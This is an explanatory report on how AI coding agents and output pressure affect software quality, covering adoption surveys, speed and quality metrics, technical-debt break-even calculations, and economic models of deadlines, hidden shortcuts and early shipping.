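# Productivity Pressure and Code Quality in AI-Assisted Software Development

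## AI coding tools and the measures of speed and quality

AI coding tools are programs that write or change software at a person's request. They run on large language models, which learn from text and code and generate more of both. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, appeared in June 2022 and suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. Four years later, developers give these tools whole tasks and get finished changes back. Some employers now require their staff to use AI (an AI mandate), often with an output target.

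When AI tools make code this easy to write, does pressure for output lower the quality of the software, and who is harmed if it does? The person who gains from speed is often not the one harmed by it. A developer can meet this quarter's target with code that a colleague has to untangle next year, or that leaks a customer's address. These questions are hard to answer partly because speed is much easier to measure than quality.

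### From a written line to a release

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that her discount code fails whenever her basket contains a gift card. Someone files the report as an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and a developer takes it on. He opens a branch, a separate version of the code that he can change without affecting anyone else's, then finds the discount calculation and edits a few lines in two files. He records the edits, with a short description, as a commit, which the team can undo later.

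Once the fix looks complete, he submits a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for review before it joins the main code. A colleague or an automated reviewer inspects it (code review) and may ask for changes. If the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the pull request, or accepts it into the main code. The fix reaches the customer only when the team packages the main code into a release, with a version number and a list of what changed. If the fix then breaks something else, the team can revert it by making another change that undoes the first.

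*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this path as typical on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting platform, which Microsoft owns. Counts of pull requests and releases miss the large amount of work that doesn't follow it. A developer working alone may commit straight to the main code without a pull request, and a web service may go live many times a day without a numbered release.

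### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete suggests the next lines while a developer types. The developer still decides what to build, finds the right place in the code, accepts or rejects each suggestion, and does all the later work. In the shop's code, autocomplete might finish the line that subtracts the discount once the developer has found the faulty line.

Interactive agents spread from early 2025. An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. A program sends the model the task, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The program carries out the action, first asking the developer's permission if the action is sensitive and the settings require it. It then adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model.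 This repeats until a reply marks the task as complete. The developer watches an interactive agent work, steers it, approves its edits and remains responsible for bringing the result into the project.

A developer can assign a task to an autonomous agent and leave it to work unsupervised. GitHub launched one in May 2025 that developers can assign issues to as they would to a human colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests, puts its commits into a draft pull request and notifies the developer. The developer only has to describe the task and review the result. If the review is careless, the developer may contribute no more than a one-sentence description and a click to approve the code.

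The line between the two kinds of agent is blurry because it depends more on how developers supervise an agent than on which software they use. Demirer and colleagues, who call the two kinds synchronous and asynchronous, note that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in either mode. Developers can also set an interactive agent to carry out every action without asking for approval. Robbes and colleagues attribute that choice to particularly trusting users, or to careful ones who have isolated the agent and written extensive tests.

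Coding agents are now in common use. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% were using agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells such tools, and its figures combine agents that run on the developer's own machine with agents that run in the cloud. The nearest recent number for autocomplete is the 21% who used GitHub Copilot at work, down from 29% a year earlier, but it is a poor proxy because Copilot now includes agents too. The best indicator of more hands-off work is the share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's first draft. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), that share was more than 40% in September 2026, or some 110 million pull requests, up from 17% in March. The count does not measure how closely anyone watched the agent while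 it wrote.

Other surveys have found lower numbers. In an April 2026 poll by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, published in *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. The gap between this figure and JetBrains' 68% is probably due more to differences in the respondents and the questions than to rapid adoption in the weeks between the surveys. Stack Overflow asked about work of any kind, and its respondents included students and academic researchers.

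Another approach is to look for the traces that agents leave in public projects, such as configuration files or a credit line in a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates the share of GitHub projects with such traces at 15–19% for mid-October 2025. Robbes and colleagues put the share at 22–29% in February 2026 and 32–38% by the end of May. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), the same team found traces in 72–76% of projects started after August 2025. All of these figures likely undercount agent use, since developers can switch the traces off. They also include projects with any amount of use, down to a single commit.

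### Measures of speed

Task time is the time between starting a set task and finishing it. It is the most direct measure of speed, and experiments rely on it. But it excludes later review and repair, so a developer can get a better score by calling a fix finished before fully testing it.

Commits are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor measure of useful output. EconoTimes reported that GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. This does not show that developers produced five times as much useful software that month, because the count also depends on how often they commit. One developer may record ten small commits where another records one large one, and an agent that commits after every step raises the total without adding anything a user would notice.

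Merged pull requests are a somewhat better measure, because somebody had to accept each one. They still vary enormously in size, and fixing a typo counts the same as adding a new payment system. The bigger problem here is that the count also rises if reviewers under pressure approve changes with less scrutiny, so an increase alone could mean either faster work or laxer review.

Releases are the measure closest to what users receive, and AI tools increase them much less than they increase commits. However, a release may have no users, and its timing is partly a business decision. Releases are also rare. Demirer and colleagues had to drop most of their developers from the analysis of releases because those developers had made none in the weeks before they adopted a tool.

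Commits and merged pull requests per week or month are the usual measures of throughput, the amount of work finished per period.

### Measures of quality

No single number stands for quality. The usual measures each pick up one way in which software goes wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Errors that make software behave wrongly, usually from bug reports or failed tests | Errors nobody has found yet; a team that tests harder will find more |
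| Reverts | Merged changes that a later change undoes | Faults that developers patch instead of undoing; working code that is hard to maintain |
| Churn | The share of new code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it | The reason for the rewrite: healthy revision looks the same as repair |
| Duplication | Code that repeats other code in the project | Copies with enough small differences to escape the search; whether a given copy does any harm |
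| Static-analysis warnings | Likely problems that a program finds by reading code without running it | Code that is tidy but does the wrong thing; some warnings are also false alarms |
| Code complexity | A score for how hard the branches and nesting are to follow | Misleading names and poor overall design; some problems need many branches |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that an attacker could exploit | Undiscovered flaws; a plain count also gives a trivial flaw the weight of a disastrous one |
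| Incidents | Outages, data losses and break-ins in running software | Near misses, and harm that has not happened yet; the cause may also lie outside the code |

The revert rate deserves particular care, because companies have it to hand and it sounds reassuring. Go back to the shop, and suppose that the developer, or his agent, did not correct the discount calculation but pasted a second version of it into the gift-card file. The tests pass, the customer is happy and nobody reverts anything. A year later the sales tax changes. Another developer updates one copy, does not know about the other, and the shop starts charging some customers the wrong amount. The revert rate for the original change is still zero. A duplication check would have caught the problem on the first day. (A team may also take such a shortcut knowingly, as a loan against future work, which is why developers speak of technical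 debt.)

Totals and rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a project of 100,000 lines has 500 static-analysis warnings, and with AI it grows to 200,000 lines and 800 warnings. Warnings per thousand lines have fallen from 5 to 4, but the maintainers have 300 more warnings to deal with. It is reasonable to use the rate to judge the tool and the total to judge the maintenance work.

Linking changes in a quality measure to AI use is also difficult. GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, reported rising churn and duplication in the period after Copilot's release. Robbes and colleagues object that GitClear had no record of which developers used Copilot, so other causes could explain the rise. They also cite Xiao and colleagues, who had explicit traces of AI use and found no significant change in churn after adoption. Even detailed data on speed may include little about quality.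 Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers but could infer quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads.

### Two ways to make a fair comparison

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who may use the AI tool, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, skill, experience and enthusiasm are spread about evenly across the two groups, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from the tool. Because resources are limited, trials tend to be small and short, and researchers cannot learn from an afternoon's trial how hard the code will be to maintain in three years.

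Where nobody can randomize, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters over the same time. Here is an invented example, with the average number of static-analysis warnings per project:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted an agent | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Similar projects that did not | 90 | 110 | +20 |

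Warnings rose by 50 in the projects that adopted the agent, but they also rose by 20 in the projects that didn't, perhaps because all the projects were growing. The estimated effect of the agent is therefore 50 − 20 = 30 extra warnings. Counting only the adopters' increase would overstate the effect as 50, and comparing the two groups only in the "after" column would overstate it as 40.

That answer assumes that, without the agent, the adopters would also have gained 20. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption and choose the comparison group with care. Developers tend to pick up a new tool during a busy spell, when their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks and was also at work on the matching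 date. They took the comparison figures from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 a developer with no visible trace of AI might well have been using it privately. This means that anything else that changed between the two years can affect the estimate. They also ran the same procedure on two coding tools that involve no AI and found very small effects, which is good evidence that the matching mostly controls for busy spells.

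### Selection effects

The busy spell is an example of a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people, tasks or projects studied differ from those left out. Most of the evidence on AI coding has some form of this bias. GitHub found that new repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as new repositories without one. EconoTimes cautioned that the comparison alone does not show that the configuration caused the gap. Ambitious projects may be more likely to set up an agent.

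Surveys are subject to selection bias. Respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey volunteer, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation, as Our World in Data warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

Developers also choose which tasks to give AI, and this can bias comparisons between AI-written and human code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used AI to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) adds that 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it. If developers give AI the familiar, easily checked tasks and keep the harder work, AI-written code can show fewer defects than human code without being any better. AI-written code can also look worse than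 it is if a team gives its agents the tedious repairs in the worst part of the code.

Review also filters the code that gets measured, since reverts and churn usually describe code that a reviewer has already approved. A team that rejects many bad AI-written pull requests may end up with sound merged code, but none of the quality measures in the table counts the hours its reviewers spend on the rejected ones.

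## When a shortcut in code pays: the economics of technical debt

A shortcut in code can be worth taking. Developers usually discuss shortcuts in terms of debt, a comparison that comes from a short report by Ward Cunningham (1992). *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* describes how a small team built software for managing short-term securities by starting from a working prototype and rewriting parts of it many times. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development as long as the team promptly repays it with a rewrite, but until then "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". He warned that enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

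The online shop's pasted discount calculation is a typical case. The principal is the work needed to fix the shortcut, here perhaps a day to merge the two copies into one. The interest is the extra work the shortcut causes until then, such as making every change to the discount rules twice.

"Technical debt" originally meant first-draft code that reflected an honest but incomplete understanding of the problem. Developers have since stretched the term to cover almost any bad code. *Tech Debt* (Hammant, 2017) quotes the programmer Gregory Brown's objection that code that brought no benefit somewhere else is just "technical damage". The objection matters more now that AI writes so much code. An agent that pastes a second copy of a calculation, when it could have reused the first just as quickly, gives the team more code to maintain without having saved any time.

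### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Unlike a bank loan, a shortcut in code has an unknown interest rate. The second copy of the shop's discount rules creates no extra work if the rules never change again, but a lot if they change every month. Hammant recalls a rival metaphor that Steve Freeman proposed in 2010, the "unhedged call option". Someone who sells such an option collects a fee today and may later owe nothing, or a ruinous amount.

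The developer who takes a shortcut may also not be the one who deals with the consequences. At the shop, the problems fell to a later colleague and to customers who had never agreed to the shortcut. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes a similar shift in open-source projects, where the extra review and rework falls to the most experienced people.

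Martin Fowler objects in *Technical Debt* that the debt metaphor makes borrowing look better than it is. Someone who takes out a mortgage enjoys the house for decades, but a team that neglects its design gets ahead only briefly, because the mess soon loses it more time than it saved. Fowler thinks teams reach that point within weeks, not months. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, many shortcuts put teams behind even before the deadline they were meant to meet.

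### A break-even calculation

Suppose a shortcut saves S developer-days now. It then adds c days of work a month until someone fixes it, which takes P days. Let q be the chance that the product survives another month, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below one, because a day of work next year matters less than a day now.

If the team never repays the debt, it pays interest of c each month that the product survives, so the expected cost is c·q + c·q² + c·q³ + … = c·q/(1 − q). If the team repays after one month, it pays one month's interest c plus the principal P, but only if the product survives that month, so the expected cost is q·(c + P).

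The numbers below are illustrative. The shortcut saves 10 days and costs 1 extra day a month.

| | Expected cost of never repaying | Expected cost of repaying after one month | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, P = 12 | 9 days | 11.7 days | Yes, if the team never repays |
| q = 0.97, P = 12 | 32.3 days | 12.6 days | No |
| q = 0.97, P = 3 | 32.3 days | 3.9 days | Yes, if the team repays soon |

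At q = 0.9, the product probably won't last the year. The shortcut saves 10 days of work and adds 9 later, and the team should leave it alone because repairing it would take more time than it would save. At q = 0.97, the product will probably be around for years, and the same shortcut takes more time than it saves whether or not the team repairs it. A shortcut that is never repaired breaks even at q = S/(S + c), or about 0.91 here.

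If AI agents cut the repair from 12 days to 3, the shortcut again saves time overall, even in the long-lived product, but only if the team makes the repair. If the team puts it off for nine months, the expected extra work reaches 10 days, which cancels the saving. If the team will either repair the code after a month or never repair it, the chance of repair must be about 79% for the shortcut to break even.

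### Start-ups, and shortcuts that endanger users

Start-ups often build something quickly just to find out whether anyone wants it. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, model this case, treating the repair as a bill that arrives only if the idea succeeds. Their paper is pure theory and contains no data. Let v be the chance that the idea proves right and d the discount factor. If the idea fails, the company may still reuse some of the code in its next product, and R is the extra value that carefully written code would have for that purpose. The quick version is then the better choice when

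S > d·[v·P + (1 − v)·R].

With S = 10 and P = 12 again, a 30% chance of success and no discounting, the shortcut's expected loss is only 3.6 days if failure means closing the company, because R is then zero. If failure means changing direction, and careful code would be worth 10 days more in the new product, the expected loss rises to 3.6 + 7 = 10.6 days. That exceeds the 10 days saved, so the careful version is better. Building as roughly as possible whenever the future is most uncertain is therefore bad general advice, because it suits companies that will throw the code away and many won't.

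Technical debt can also be a reason to wait longer before committing to a promising product. In an illustrative calculation by Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, a company with no technical debt should commit once it is 57% confident in the idea, while a company with a lot of it should wait until it is 88% confident, because committing means paying for all the repairs.

They exclude what they call toxic shortcuts, such as an unpatched security hole or a customer database with no backups, which can cause a loss next week whether or not the product eventually succeeds. To identify one, they ask whether the company would still have paid any of the cost if it closed tomorrow. A toxic shortcut is never better than the same shortcut without the hazard, but it can still beat the careful version if the hazard is small and the company is not looking far ahead. That comparison counts only the company's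 own losses, so it leaves out much of the harm when a customer's address leaks. Break-even calculations like the ones above are a reasonable guide for duplicated code but a poor one for security.

### What debt cost before AI assistants

*Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) describes a study in which 43 developers at six companies reported how much of their working time they had lost to technical debt. They reported twice a week for seven weeks in late 2016. Across 473 reports, the average loss was 23%. The median was 17%, because a few developers lost far more than the rest (six of them lost more than half their time). In a repeat of the study at another company, 47 developers lost an average of 28.5% of the time they spent on their main task.

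In a 20-day working month, 23% is about 4.6 days per developer, which is the interest on all of a team's shortcuts combined. This doesn't show that the shortcuts were a mistake, because nobody measured how much time they had saved.

The developers also said, in 24% of their reports, that existing debt had forced them to add more, though in over half of those cases only to a very small extent. Interviews suggest how debt can lead to more debt, since most of the interviewees who explained the new debt blamed time pressure, and the time lost to existing debt adds to that pressure.

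These figures depend on developers' estimates of how long the work would have taken in better code, which nobody could observe. The companies came from the researchers' industrial contacts, and two-thirds of the original group worked on embedded systems (software built into devices). Still, reports on the previous few days are probably more reliable than the one-off guesses behind some higher figures. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, practitioners estimated the loss at 36%. The often-repeated 42% comes from a white paper by the payments company Stripe.

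In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) used project records from 39 commercial codebases to measure the effects of poor code quality. They graded 30,737 files with Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains duplication, overgrown functions and similar problems. Files scoring below 4 had an average of 3.7 reported defects, about 15 times the average of 0.25 for files scoring 8 or more. Tasks in the low-scoring files took 124% longer on average than tasks in the high-scoring files, and the longest took about nine times as long.

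I would not read the fifteenfold difference as what a team would gain by cleaning up.

 

The study is good evidence that bad code and slow work go together, but much weaker evidence about how far one causes the other. Messy code can cause defects, but defects can also lead to hurried repairs that make code messy. The study counts defects per file without adjusting for size, so a large, busy file would collect more defects even if it were well written. Only 350 files, about 1% of the total, fell into the worst group. All the codebases belonged to users of CodeScene, which sells the Code Health score and employs Tornhill.

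### The case that AI will repay the debt

Refactoring means improving the design of code without changing what it does, and it is the usual way to reduce technical debt. The work is often tedious but has a clear goal, so it suits an agent well. The programmer Simon Willison hands such tasks to agents that run in the background, then merges the result, asks for changes or discards it. He finds this takes so little effort that teams can stop tolerating even minor flaws.

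In *This is a Time of Technical Deflation*, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro (2026) makes the same argument about prices in general. Deflation normally hurts borrowers because money becomes harder to get. But technical debt is repaid in work, which is getting cheaper, so the burden shrinks while the team waits.

A cheap repair is worthless if it introduces a bug. *ACE* (2025) describes a tool that checks each AI refactoring and keeps only those that improve the code's Code Health score and preserve its behaviour. Behaviour is harder to check than the score, especially in old code with few tests, which is often where the debt is.

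The most detailed account of repaying technical debt on a large scale comes from OpenAI. In five months, a team that began with three engineers used the company's Codex agent to build an internal product of about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) reports that the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up the agent's code and could not keep up. They then wrote their standards into the project as rules and set background agents to look for violations and submit repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

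This is an example of P falling to almost nothing for some kinds of debt. But the product is young, and the company that sells the agent built it from scratch around the agent. Lopopolo gives no measurements of the remaining debt, and he says the team does not yet know how well the design of such a system will hold up over the years.

### The case that debt will outrun repayment

Faster repairs favour shortcuts only if everything else stays the same. Suppose agents make all programming four times faster, so that S falls to 2.5 days, c to a quarter of a day and P to 3 days. At q = 0.97, repaying after a month now takes about 3.2 days to save 2.5, so the shortcut still loses, as it did before. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari draw attention to the fall in S. When careful code is also quicker to write, a team has less reason to write the careless version.

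A bolder view is that teams should postpone repairs until better AI arrives. In *Negative-interest tech debt*, the developer Jesse Duffield (2026) suggests that a bad design decision may be easier to fix in six months than today, even if a lot of new code depends on it by then. He describes such debt as having a negative interest rate, but calls relying on this a gamble.

Duffield, though, uses "interest" to mean growth in the cost of the repair. The team still pays c for every month it waits. In the example with q = 0.97 and P = 12, waiting another month is worthwhile only if the cost of the repair falls by more than about 5% in that month, a rate that would nearly halve it in a year. Once P is down to 6, the required fall is about 14% a month. So even rapid progress in AI justifies only a limited delay, unless it also lowers the monthly interest.

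Duke, replying to Duffield, points out that AI devalues new features as fast as it reduces technical debt. Competitors may be able to copy a rushed feature in a week. On this view, shipping first and repairing later makes sense only if a company has a real advantage in being first.

Agents can also make a debt grow. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the project, including poor ones. If copying raises the interest on the example shortcut by 2% a month, the expected time lost by never repaying it rises from 32 days to about 92. This is a strong argument for making repairs daily, as his team does.

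Agents can also increase debt by adding more shortcuts, even if each one is quicker to repair. If a team goes from one shortcut a month that takes 12 days to repair to ten a month that take 3 days each, full repayment rises from 12 days a month to 30. If the team repairs only half of the new shortcuts, after a year it has 60 left, which add 60 days of work a month in interest, or the full-time work of about three developers. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari interpret the early studies of AI-generated code as suggesting that debt builds up faster and persists.

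Technical debt would probably still matter if agents did all the work, because messy code seems to raise their costs too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests written by agents and found that AI review and repair used more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, when the existing code was less healthy. The reviewing agents took more turns on unhealthy code but did not raise more comments. Even when code is clean, people may not understand it, and *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats that loss of understanding as a separate debt.

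The biggest uncertainty is whether teams will make the repairs at all, because price was never the only obstacle. Managers in the study by Besker and colleagues knew much less than their developers about the time lost to debt, and none of the companies tracked it. In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025), developers say they often sneak repairs into maintenance work because leaders rarely approve time for them. Running a background agent requires less approval than spending a week of a developer's time, so there is good reason to expect teams to repay more debt than in the past. But someone still has to set up the agent and check its changes, and they could spend that time on the next feature instead.

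## Why firms and markets may ship too early

A shortcut that wastes time overall can still benefit the people who take it. Suppose a team at the online shop saves 10 days by skipping work, but the omission later takes up 4 days of the team's time and 9 days of customer support's. The team gains 6 days, while the company as a whole loses 3. A shortcut is rational if its benefits outweigh its harms across everyone affected, and excessive if they don't. By this standard, software full of bugs may still have shipped at the right time, because customers also lose by waiting.

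Some excessive shortcuts are honest mistakes that people can learn from. Excessive shortcuts are harder to correct when the person who chooses them doesn't bear the consequences.

### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, describes a team that was late installing software in a new factory. The developers met their deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

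Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, who cites the case, models such decisions as a game in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). Two developers compete for one manager's favour. Each receives a deadline, which with probability p is too tight for careful work. Neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer whose deadline is too tight must either admit the delay or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect.

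Admitting a delay harms a developer's career by an amount C, but only if her colleague appears to be on time. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, which harms each developer by Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and by Q₂ if both do. The developers care about quality, but they care more about their careers, so C is larger than Q₁ or Q₂.

Suppose she expects her colleague to be honest. Admitting the delay then hurts her only if the colleague's deadline was realistic, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C. A shortcut costs her Q₁. Honesty is the better choice when

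(1 − p)·C ≤ Q₁, which means p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C.

With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If a quarter of deadlines are impossible, she loses 3 by admitting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. If three-quarters are impossible, she loses only 1 by admitting the delay, so she admits it.

Austin advises setting deadlines so tight that people often miss them, because missing one then carries little stigma. Adding slack, the usual remedy, makes impossible deadlines rarer, but if misses are too rare to reduce the stigma, people still take a shortcut whenever they face an impossible deadline.

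If she instead expects her colleague to take shortcuts, the colleague will always appear to be on time, so admitting a delay will always cost her the full 4. With Q₂ = 3 and three-quarters of deadlines impossible, her expected cost is 5.5 if she is honest, including the harm from her colleague's likely shortcut, and 2.75 if she takes a shortcut too. A team that is used to hiding shortcuts can therefore keep hiding them however tight the deadlines are.

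In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) report the first laboratory tests of the model, which used these same penalties. In one experiment, 48 students simply chose between quality and a shortcut, and in the other, 124 students did small web-programming tasks.

| | 40% of deadlines impossible | 90% of deadlines impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only: students who kept quality high when the deadline was impossible | 25% | 79% |
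| Choices only: shortcuts as a share of all tasks | 30% | 19% |
| Programming: students who kept quality high when the deadline was impossible | 43% | 60% |
| Programming: shortcuts as a share of all tasks | 26% | 36% |

Students were more honest when impossible deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, though the change came well above the threshold of 0.5 and was never complete. But tighter deadlines also gave them more occasions to cheat, and total shortcuts rose in the programming experiment. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality, but this is a more favorable conclusion than that result warrants.

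Derek Jones, who writes the software-engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, objects that nobody can estimate the model's variables in a real company. He also suggests that regular code review would expose a developer who takes a shortcut alone. The model is probably more useful for explaining why shortcuts persist than for setting deadlines.

The model also suggests that AI tools would relieve the pressure if they made impossible deadlines less common, which faster work does only if the deadlines stay the same. If managers halve every deadline because AI halves the time an average task takes, any task on which AI saves less than half the time becomes harder to finish on schedule.

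### When a measure becomes a target

Managers who can't see quality tend to reward what they can count. In StickyMinds' *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality*, a developer complains that programmers get criticised as unproductive for spending too long on testing, while "no one ever, ever got a bad review" for sloppy code.

The wider problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. If an employer orders developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merge, as at least one has done, they can meet the target by finishing twice as much work. They can also split each change in two, which does little harm and may make review easier, but makes the count useless as a record of output. Or they can approve one another's changes after a glance, which lets more faults through.

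Estimates suffer in the same way. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a 2019 review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, cites a study by Jemielniak in which some engineers admitted that they estimated tasks by guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear. According to INFORMS, Austin proposes keeping two dates, a realistic one for planning and an earlier one to motivate developers. This keeps the deadline from distorting the plan, provided nobody punishes developers for missing the earlier date.

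### Time pressure in software projects before AI

Kuutila and colleagues gathered 102 papers on time pressure. Among those that measured outcomes, nine found lower quality under pressure and three found higher quality. Two of those three results were indistinguishable from chance, and the third was a correlation that did not control for other differences between projects. Some of the nine were also statistically weak, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Still, on balance, the evidence suggests that pressure lowers quality.

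Pressure also tends to speed up work. Seven papers found a gain in efficiency, two found a gain that reversed when the pressure became too great, and two found a loss. In an experiment with 130 students, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working independently could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, although someone would have to remove duplicate reports. A company may therefore benefit from hurrying people when several of them can do the same task and it can combine their results.

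The best-known case of harmless schedule pressure comes from *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003). The study used records from 1984–1994 at an IT company with about $1 billion in annual revenue, and measured pressure as the share of a team's own time estimate that management cut. Pressure had no significant effect on quality. Projects finished soonest when management cut 55% of the estimate, and took the least labour when it cut 74%.

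Those cuts are startlingly large, possibly because teams padded their estimates. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on quality. It counted only defects found in system and acceptance testing, before the customer took over the software, so it would have recorded none from the shortcut at the factory.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the type of work. Engineers at one telecoms company named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects overall, but of 70% of faulty algorithms and only 17% of missing or wrong features. At another company, budget pressure led at least 12 teams to repeat the same cheap patch because none would pay for a company-wide solution. Each team protected its own budget at the company's expense, without any influence from competitors or careless customers.

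Code review seems especially vulnerable to time pressure. In a survey of 226 people in the industry, also covered by Kuutila and colleagues, 75% cited time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common one. This is worrying for AI-assisted work, where developers spend less of their time writing code and more of it checking code. In another study, a large software company had some success with buffer periods, when teams stopped coding and could take stock. Teams that had these periods kept to their schedules better.

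### Buyers who cannot see quality

Customers often don't punish a company for poor work because they can't recognise it. A shopkeeper choosing between two checkout programs can compare their prices and features in an afternoon, but she has no practical way to find out which one has more security holes.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, used the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain the consequences. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

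Software vendors choose how good their product will be, and they may never do careful work if customers can't see it. Suppose thorough testing adds $200 per customer to a vendor's costs and saves each customer $500 in breakdowns. Customers would pay for the testing if they could see it. Since they can't, a vendor that tests thoroughly gets the same price as one that doesn't and earns $200 less per sale. Both vendors therefore skip the testing, and a net saving of $300 per customer is lost.

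Certification could solve this, but it matters who hires the evaluator. The US government used to evaluate security products that it would rely on itself. Under the later, international Common Criteria scheme, the vendor picks and pays the evaluator, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and didn't find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than typical ones, but the incentive he describes doesn't depend on them.

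Even an obvious fault can last for years. Ibrahim Diallo's *Why Companies Don't Fix Bugs* (2025) describes how players of GTA Online waited up to 20 minutes for the game to load until an outsider found a 13-line fix that cut loading times by 70%. The bug was eight years old, and players knew about it, but they couldn't get the same game from anyone else.

### Races between vendors

Anderson traces the rush to market to three features of software: a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make while the rest cost almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around one product find it costly to switch. Together these features tend to give one company most of the market, so being early matters enormously. He calls "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. The vendor of a new platform also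 has to attract other companies' developers, so it has a reason to leave out compulsory security, which would make their work harder.

Shipping early may be rational for the vendor but wasteful for society. Suppose that shipping a month early gives customers $1 million of extra use, costs them $2 million in failures and moves $5 million of profit from a rival to the vendor. The vendor would ship early even if it had to compensate its customers in full. Society would lose $1 million, because the $5 million is only a transfer between firms.

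Better tools don't remove this incentive. In *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore observe that programmers had better tools and training than ten years earlier and could write more secure software, but had little economic reason to. Duke expects rivals to copy faster with AI. That would weaken the incentive, but only where customers can also switch easily.

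### Selling first and fixing later

A vendor can also ship early because it expects to repair the product afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) show in *Sell First, Fix Later* that this suits software better than physical goods, because developing a patch costs the same whether ten people install it or ten million. The larger the market, the more a vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later.

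A simplified version of the argument shows the condition. Let N be the number of customers, m the extra revenue per customer from early release, b the part of each customer's losses from bugs that the vendor ends up bearing, and F the cost of the patch. Early release pays when

N·(m − b) > F.

If m is $10, b is $4 and F is $300,000, the vendor needs more than 50,000 customers. A carmaker that must repair every car separately has no such threshold, because it gains or loses on each car regardless of market size.

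If AI cut the cost of the patch to $75,000, 12,500 customers would be enough, and many more companies could afford to sell first and fix later. But AI can also find bugs before release, so the product need not ship with more of them. The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds that early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, so a company that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier.

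A monopolist in the model releases its software later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is probably because its high price keeps its market small, which weakens its incentive to release early. In the 2003 version's model of two competitors, the company with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but better support afterwards. That could bring the release date closer to the social optimum or make it too early. A buggy early release is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a vendor shipped too soon.

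Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), however, find in *Screening in digital monopolies* that a monopolist selling digital goods invests too little in its best version. They study the quality of the top product, not how long a vendor keeps testing it, so both results can hold.

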